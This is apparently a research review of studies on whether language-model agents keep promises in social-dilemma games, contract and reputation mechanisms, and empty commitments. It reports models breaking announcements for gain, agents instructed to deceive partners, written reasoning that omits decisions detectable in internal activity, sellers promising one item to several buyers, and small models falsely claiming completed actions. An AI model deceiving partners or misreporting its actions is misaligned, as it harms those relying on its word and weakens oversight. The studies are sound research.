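The researchers tested each model alone. In a prompt, they gave it the rules, what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. They asked five times for every distinct combination of announcements and used the most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with group size.

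Breaking a promise sometimes helps everybody. Suppose three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they take more than 9 fish in total. One announces a catch of 2, and the others announce 4 each. If all three keep their word, their combined catch of 10 makes the lake collapse and they get nothing. If the first catches only 1, the lake survives and all three eat. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted departures from announced actions by who would gain if the other players did as they had announced.

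| Kind of departure | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often models made it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No loss | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Gains | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No gain | 19.3% |

When models could gain by breaking a promise, they did so about half as often if it would hurt the group as if it would not. In two of the games, the diner's dilemma and public goods, breaking a promise for gain always hurt the group.

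### Whether these were the models' promises

The researchers wrote the announcements, which changes how to interpret the 56.6%. An agent that ignored its assigned announcement and picked the action it preferred would depart from the announcement half the time in a game with two actions and five times out of six, or 83% of the time, in a game with six. Three of the games have two actions and three have six, so such an agent would depart from its announcements 66.7% of the time on average.

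GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% at every group size. The average of 56.6% is lower, so the announcements seem to have constrained some models. Qwen3-30B, for example, never departed from its announcement in the public goods game.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too. But an agent that writes its own announcement can choose one it is willing to keep, while the models in this study often had to choose between the announcement they were given and a higher payoff. In Singh's account of public commitments, only an agent's own communications can commit it, so the assigned announcements would not count as commitments.

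On the other hand, each model's prompt described the announcement as the model's own, and the model had no other information about its past. In ordinary use, an agent's record of its earlier promises is often also text in its prompt.

The prompt also included the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." There was no later round and no penalty, so an agent that followed this instruction would break any announcement that would lower its payout. The experiment therefore tests whether agents keep their announcements despite an explicit instruction to earn as much as possible, and most of the models usually did not.

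Shi and colleagues also asked whether the models recognised that they were breaking promises. They had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and score each from 1 to 5 for this awareness. In 49.6% of cases, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. Only 16.3% received a 4 or 5, the scores for openly describing a broken promise or reasoning strategically about it. GPT-5-mini's reasoning left out the announcement 83% of the time, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B.

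The researchers conclude that most promise-breaking came from pursuing payoff without reflection rather than from deliberate deception. The evidence is weak, because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning" and a model can leave out something that influenced it. The reasoning also may not match the action. In one published example, the recorded choice is 5 fish, but the reasoning supports the announced catch of 0.

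### Announcements that the models wrote

In *When Agents Lie*, a July follow-up, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made its announcement after reading any earlier ones, and then chose its action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5.

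The prompts again told agents to maximise their final payout. They also asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it planned to say, and later asked for its "ACTUAL" action, which they described as private. This wording may have suggested to the models that their actions could differ from their statements.

The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

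| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| El Farol bar | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29 | 62 | 66 |
| Public goods | 26 | 20 | 88 |
| Weakest link | 15 | 0 | 25 |

Agents broke 49% of the announcements they had written themselves, averaged over all 18 combinations. The earlier experiment used different models, so the two averages are not directly comparable, but agents clearly break promises even when researchers did not assign them. The rate also varied with the situation for the same model, as Llama broke almost every announcement about going to the bar but few about fishing.

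In about 79% of the broken promises, the agent's private plan already differed from what it announced. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where the figure was only 4.5%. Its agents mostly announced what they had planned and then did something else.

Over the ten rounds, many groups became more honest, though not always more cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. They still ordered the expensive dish and earned about 2.00 each, but they no longer announced that they would order the cheap one. In public goods, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, when it earned 5.03, barely more than the 5.00 that players get when nobody contributes. Claude became both more honest and more cooperative in that game. It broke 100% of its announcements in the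 first round and 8% in the last, while its earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07.

GPT-5.2 moved the other way in the volunteer's dilemma, from 10% in the first round to 33% in the last.

### Broken announcements that did no harm

In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements and did better than the other two groups. With five diners, everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Whatever the others order, a diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, because it is worth 5 more than the cheap one and adds only 1.2 to the diner's share of the bill.

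GPT-5.2's agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. Although the two groups broke their announcements about equally often, GPT-5.2's agents were defecting and Llama's were cooperating.

The Llama agents nearly always chose a different dish from the one they announced, so an agent that had noticed this pattern would have predicted the dish correctly nearly every time. The pattern does not seem to have made the Llama agents trust one another, since their average trust score was 1.07, where 1 means that the other agent "will definitely defect/lie".

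Agents can also keep most of their announcements and still do badly. In the weakest-link game, GPT-5.2 broke only 15% of its announcements but earned 0.62 per round, while Claude broke none and earned the maximum of 5. The deviation rate measures whether agents' actions match their announcements, so a designer has to look at the actions themselves to find out whether the group cooperated.

### When models read announcements differently

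Shi and colleagues also mixed models in the same group. In the diner's dilemma, they had a single Llama agent announce first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents. The Llama agent earned 0.82 per round, and the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents instead, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. When the others announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, and then helped pay for the expensive dishes they ordered instead. More information made this worse, as a Llama agent that announced last, after hearing everybody else, earned 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

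The explanation may not fit every mixture. With two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the result reversed, and the Llama agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents.

In mixed groups, GPT and Claude both ordered the expensive dish throughout and earned 2.00, so neither exploited the other. At first they announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive one. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although their earnings did not increase.

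Chopra and Singh's buyer and seller also understood the same promise differently, but both acted in good faith. Here one side profits from the misunderstanding and has no reason to clear it up. A shared rule about what an announcement means might help, as Jennings's conventions do for teams. Shi and colleagues leave this for later work.

### Instructions to be kind or deceptive

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether telling an agent to be considerate makes its promises reliable. Pairs of agents, all built on Gemma 3 12B, exchanged messages and played the prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds. Neutral agents' only aim was their own payoff. The researchers told benevolent agents not to deceive or take advantage of their opponents, and told deceptive agents to mislead them. The researchers also reversed one action in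 ten at random, so a partner could not be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

| Type of agent | Broken pledges to cooperate | Information in a message about the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.1% | 0.49 bits |
| Benevolent | 0% | 0.50 bits |
| Deceptive | 84% | 0.02 bits |

A message that fully reveals which of two equally likely actions an agent will choose carries 1 bit of information. The neutral and benevolent agents' messages carried about half a bit beyond what a partner could infer from the last round's actions. The deceptive agents' messages carried almost no information.

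Self-interested agents kept nearly 99% of their pledges, so the benevolent instruction could improve little. Shi and colleagues got very different results, and several features of this experiment could explain the difference. Each agent had only one opponent and could retaliate against cheating by defecting. Agents were told that there was a 70% chance of another round and were asked which action served their "long-run interest". Each agent also chose its action for the round before writing its message, so the message could simply report that decision.

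The benevolent agents were honest but not especially cooperative. When paired with each other, they earned 1.90 each per round, compared with 2.33 for paired neutral agents. Two agents that always tried to cooperate would have earned about 2.9 each, allowing for the random reversals.

A considerate agent can also be easier to exploit. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran a second game in which four agents each chose to harvest apples or clean up the pollution that stops apples from growing. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent had said it would clean. The others could not punish it as a player can in the prisoner's dilemma, because cleaning benefits everyone who harvests.

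This experiment also gives a reason to doubt the awareness scores in the first study by Shi and colleagues. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a program to predict from a deceptive agent's private reasoning whether the agent intended to keep its pledge, and the program did no better than chance. Another program, given the model's internal activity at the moment of choice, distinguished pledges the agent intended to keep from those it didn't perfectly. That activity may reflect only the action the model was about to name, so the result does not prove that the model planned to deceive. But it shows that written reasoning can leave out a decision already present in the model.

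Tewolde and colleagues warn that simple ways of making models more prosocial may fail under real incentives and as models become more capable. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes a more precise prompt, based on a measure of how much weight a person gives to other people's welfare. The prompt is meant to make models play more like human participants, who do not always cooperate either.

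Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself through further training, has had less testing. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained versions of a model on invented documents that described AI users as either considerate or hostile. The version trained on hostile descriptions portrayed its user as manipulative in 36% of its free-text answers. Versions trained on stories about good or bad luck did so in 4%, so the effect did not come from negative training material in general. This suggests that training can change how much a model trusts others, but the experiment did not test whether it makes the model's own promises more reliable.

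### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to act until its user writes again. In that case it can't keep the promise, even with no temptation to break it, and researchers can check this as soon as it makes the promise. *Empty Commitments* measured how often this happens by giving models 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder or a message when a task finishes. The basic prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", so the models had no payoff to maximise.

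Four small models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, had no tools and no information about when they would run. They failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most of these failures were empty promises, but in 8.7% of replies the model claimed to have done something it had not. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of its replies and never made such a false claim. It usually said it could not do what the user wanted.

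The exact failure rates are uncertain. An automatic checker running on GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the replies, and human reviewers disagreed with about three in ten of the failures it flagged among the small models. Allowing for this, the researchers put the small models' failure rate at 31.5% or more. Just over half the requests came from templates, which produced more failures than requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

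With a scheduling tool, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8%. Some replies still promised a reminder without setting one.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- Telling the small models when they could run reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but had no effect when they had a scheduler.
- A stricter prompt told them to use the right tool or admit that they could not help. It cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools and by 4.4 with a scheduler, but in the second case the models also refused 8.8 points more of the requests they could have carried out.
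- Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, and raised refusals by only 0.8 points in the second case.

Empty promises are ones the agent is unable to keep, so penalties would do little to prevent them. A checker of this kind would not have stopped the agents in the diner's dilemma from breaking their promises, because they were able to order the dish they had announced.

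### From instructed players to deployed agents

The experiments gave their models different aims and measured different things, so their rates should not be averaged or ranked.

| Experiment | Aim in the prompt | Who wrote the promise | Promises broken or replies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, one round | Maximise the final payout | Researchers | 57% of announcements |
| Shi and colleagues, ten rounds | Maximise the final payout | The model | 0% to 99% of announcements, by model and game |
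| Tirapongprasert and colleagues, neutral agents | Serve its long-run interest | The model | 1% of pledges to cooperate |
| *Empty Commitments*, no tools | Be a helpful assistant | The model | 46% of replies from small models, 4% from GPT-6.1 Sol |

In both experiments by Shi and colleagues, a model that went back on its announcement for gain was following its prompt. They warn against citing the rates from the ten-round study as estimates for deployed systems. The games also leave out much that could restrain a deployed agent, such as an owner who would be held responsible for a broken promise.

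The results are still relevant to agents that trade or negotiate. An owner who tells an agent to get the best possible price gives it an aim much like that of the players in these games. If the prompt says nothing about keeping agreements, the owner has no good reason to expect the agent to keep one when breaking it would get a better price. The ten-round study also shows that a firm cannot predict how well its agent will do by testing that agent alone, because the result depends on which models the other firms use.

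By contrast, an assistant usually gains nothing by breaking promises to its own user. In the failures that researchers have found, the assistant lacked the tools to keep a promise, lost track of it or, as Wei and colleagues showed, accepted a release from somebody with no right to give one. Even this evidence comes from simulations with scripted conversations or imitation tools, rather than from agents doing real work. Old chat logs provide little evidence because few people asked chatbots to do anything later.

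The most recent model in the announcement games was Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol is newer, and its low rate of empty promises shows that a model can become much better at recognising what it is able to do. But GPT-6.1 Sol had nothing to gain from those promises, so the result doesn't show whether it would keep a promise once doing so was against its interests.

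## Does reputation or enforcement make agents more dependable?

Language-model agents often break promises when there is no penalty for doing so, so their partners need another reason to rely on them. A visible record of past conduct could make an agent more dependable if it will need partners again and so has something to lose. An outside enforcer could apply the agreed terms even if the agent has no stake in its reputation. Records are easy to keep and require no authority over the agents, but they do little to deter an agent that plans to leave the market. Enforcement can still hold such an agent to its commitments, but somebody has to check what happened and collect what the agent owes.

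### The same models under different mechanisms

In the CoopEval experiments, Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on four social dilemmas. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. They left out the games' names so that a model would have to reason instead of recalling a standard answer.

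Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the games were:

- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2.
- **Trust game:** An investor decides whether to hand over more money to a business that will multiply it, and the business decides whether to share the returns.
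- **Public goods:** This is a three-player version of the game that Shi and colleagues used, in which each player either contributes or doesn't.

Under repetition, a model met the same partner every round. Under reputation, partners changed, and the model saw a record of its partner's last three rounds. The simpler record covered only the partner's own games, while the fuller one also covered the games of the partner's past opponents, their opponents, and so on. Repetition and reputation both gave an 80% chance of another round. With mediators and contracts, the models voted on proposals and played only once, under the winning one.

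The table shows what percentage of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 2 | 43 | 10 | 23 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 41 | 4 | 67 | 17 | 32 |
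| Repetition | 77 | 36 | 89 | 33 | 59 |
| Mediator | 83 | 67 | 81 | 47 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 80 |

Contracts and mediators did best on average, but the ranking varied by game. In the trust game, repetition beat both, and the simpler record achieved two-thirds of the possible gain. In the traveller's dilemma, a record did no better than no mechanism.

All of these mechanisms can support cooperation in theory, so the differences in results come from how the models played. A group needed only one good contract, and in the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case. A good reputation, by contrast, helps an agent only if other agents treat reliable partners better than unreliable ones.

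Mediators also required each model to delegate its decision, which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do. GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain under mediators. It sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable".

### When better-scoring models spread

Owners would probably stop using a model that kept losing points. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a population that started with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, the share of higher-scoring models grew.

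Without a mechanism, the average gain fell from 7% to 2% because the more cooperative models died out. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the gain rose to between 99% and 100%. Contracts therefore lost their advantage over repetition, even though repetition has no enforcer.

Models that exploited others did well only while there were enough models to exploit. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest score at the start and the second-lowest at the end. Claude at first earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, because it was too generous to models that sometimes defected. Such losses usually shrank as those models became rarer.

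Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation, because their method requires a score for each fixed pairing of models, and under reputation the partners change. The low scores for reputation come only from the original mixture, which included weak players such as GPT-4o. They might have risen in the simulation, as the scores for repetition did.

### Why a longer record did not help

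Only the fuller record shows whether a partner's past defections were meant as punishment, but the models did worse on average with it than with the simpler record.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the record covered in the prisoner's dilemma. With two rounds, the models got 49% of the possible gain under the simpler record and 54% under the fuller one. These figures fell to 41% and 36% with three rounds, and were 42% and 41% with four. So the fuller record was not always worse, but the models did best with two rounds under both records.

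The models' choices suggest a reason. They defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. In the first round of public goods and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected or undercut at least half the time. The records therefore soon contained defections, which led to more defections.

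Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found a similar effect with much longer histories. They tested seven models in four games, with copies of the same model playing together for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 model-game combinations, cooperation declined as the agents saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds, but only 21% when it saw 80.

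Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length largely restored cooperation, so the content of the record reduced cooperation more than its length did. A single defection and the retaliation it provokes stay visible for many rounds. But these agents kept the same partners throughout, so the result may not apply to reputation. In CoopEval, the length of the record made little difference when the game was repeated.

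CoopEval also did not let agents choose their partners, which is what Griffiths and Luck use trust for. Its models had to play whoever they met, so they could respond to a bad record only by defecting. In a market, an agent could turn down an unreliable partner and deal with a reliable one. The experiment shows that these models made poor use of records when they could not choose their partners.

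### Trading chips across a board

A CoopEval contract covers a single choice that all players make at once. In CT-Bench, a game by Wyse and colleagues, agreements last for several turns, so one player can benefit before it has to do its part.

Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. The red player starts with 14 red chips, the blue player with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green ones. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it gets nothing. Each model was told in its prompt that it was "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score".

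Players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves and then refuse to do so. Suppose both have six-move routes, and each needs two chips from the other. If both keep their promises, each finishes with ten chips and 70 points. If the red player lets the blue player pay for two of its moves and then refuses to pay for the blue player's, the red player finishes with 80 points and the blue player is stuck with 0.

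Without contracts, the default rate ranged from 1% to 94%:

| Model | Promised payments not made |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% |

These rates include cases where a player had run out of the right chips, so they may overstate how often models chose to default.

In other games, the players first negotiated a contract specifying which squares each would supply chips for. In the coded version, a separate judge model turned the agreement into structured terms, and a program moved the chips automatically. A player that could not supply a chip it owed scored zero. In the ordinary-language version, the judge reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether the contract covered the proposed move.

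On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with one in ordinary language.

Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two chips from the other, so the players still had to make further deals during the game. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with coded contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with ordinary-language contracts. When models declined to trade, they cited their contract as a reason in 94% of cases with ordinary-language contracts and 74% with coded ones. They seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as sufficient.

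The judge does not appear to have caused the problem, as Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among 1,155 moves it approved. But that check would not reveal moves it wrongly rejected.

Coded contracts did not make the models much more likely to keep promises that the contracts didn't cover. On average, the models broke 32% of such promises without a contract and 29% with a coded one, and Qwen-3-30B broke 94% either way. The players made 38% fewer of these promises under coded contracts, so the contracts helped mainly by replacing promises with automatic payments.

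### Who gained from the contracts

On half of the 80 boards, the red player could finish alone but the blue player could not. Coded contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68% on these boards and did not significantly change the red player's. The red player could have demanded more for its help, but in 49% of cases the contract gave both players the same number of squares.

Another type of contract divided the points for finishing instead of giving points for squares. On the unequal boards, 39% of these contracts promised points to only one player. The terms a contract allows can therefore affect who gains from it, even when enforcement is equally strict.

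Most of these results come from one game per board, with two copies of the same model playing each other. When Wyse and colleagues repeated GPT-4.1's games five times, the contract types ranked in the same order, but the share of ordinary-language games that both players finished changed by 10 percentage points. They also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on boards where neither player could finish alone. The table gives the first player's average score, then the second's.

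| First player and second player | No contract | Coded contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |

When Qwen-3-30B moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises. GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43 but usually failed to finish. A coded contract raised both players' scores. When GPT-4.1 played with Haiku, which kept all its promises, the contract slightly lowered their combined score, by 10 to 14 points. Because enforcement helped only with the unreliable partner, a record of which partners kept their promises would have been useful even where contracts were available.

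CT-Bench could not test the effect of such a record because its games were separate, so reputations had no time to form. Both benchmarks also made enforcement automatic and free. CoopEval's payments always arrived, and in CT-Bench a program that tracked every square and chip could enforce the coded contracts.

### Ratings in a simulated market

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a larger setting where reputations could form. It simulated a market for second-hand goods in which 100 agents bought, sold and rated one another for 30 days. Each of five models then controlled 20 agents for another week. Accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so the seller could still promise it to someone else.

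In a market with public ratings, agents had instructions to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully, but all five models still tried to promise the same item to several buyers. These attempts rose from 71 to 107 when agents had sales targets and deadlines. The ratings did not prevent the conflicting promises, but there was no market without ratings for comparison. Some sellers may have lost track of their earlier promises rather than chosen to break them.

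The researchers also told the agents to exploit other traders, for example by selling items they didn't have. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, so cheating was profitable within a week despite the ratings. A bad reputation might have cost the agents more over a longer period.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings, assuming that buyers who inspected an item would refuse it if it was missing or worse than described. Agents would have earned $17.65 a week under ordinary instructions and $18.18 when told to cheat, so inspection would have removed almost all of the reward for cheating.

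### Evidence from deployed agents

Agents already have public reputations outside simulations. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system that records agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains. Between January and May 2026, the system gained over 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains.

Most of the registrations were not working agents. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that listed a service. Reviewers could rate an agent without having dealt with it, and submitting a rating typically cost less than six US cents. Xiong and colleagues identified 59% to 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. On two of the blockchains, removing these reviewers' ratings left more than three-quarters of the rated agents with no ratings.

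A single rating could also ruin an agent's average, because the system set no useful limit on scores. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, and one new rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. The system's designers warn against using a plain average and expect users to choose which reviewers to count, but no system for rating reviewers existed yet.

Even an accurate record may not deter an agent from cheating if nobody knows who owns the agent. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that a good reputation is more valuable to keep but also more tempting to exploit, because it attracts larger jobs. Suppose an agent usually earns a profit of 20 per job, and each job has a 0.8 chance of leading to another. When a usual job arrives, that job and any that follow are worth an expected 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100. A client then pays the agent 300 in advance for a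 large job with a profit of 60. Finishing the job is worth 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 140, but keeping the money and disappearing is worth 300.

Holding the payment in escrow until an evaluator approves the work would remove this temptation. But *SoK* (2026) notes that the parties must then trust the evaluator, which could take bribes or secretly share an owner with the agent doing the work. Clients may choose evaluators by reputation, so enforcement can still require reliable records.

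None of this evidence shows how often deployed agents default on one another. The ERC-8004 registry contains ratings, but few are linked to a verifiable transaction. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded real goods for their users over one week. According to Wang and colleagues, that experiment examined how the choice of model affected users' deals, but did not check agents' conduct against transaction records.

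### A comparison that could settle the question

A direct test would give the same mixture of agents the same long series of jobs and vary only how their partners could protect themselves. Some groups would have a record based on completed transactions and could choose their partners freely. Others would have an enforcer that charged for inspections and made mistakes at a known rate, and the rest would have both or neither. In some runs, agents could return under new names or receive new goals halfway through a job.

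Researchers comparing reputation with enforcement would need to measure how often agents defaulted and how much the partner lost each time, because the total payoff can be high even when one agent loses. They could then raise the cost and error rate of enforcement until it protected partners no better than reputation records did. A designer could compare that cost and error rate with those of inspections in a real warehouse or market.
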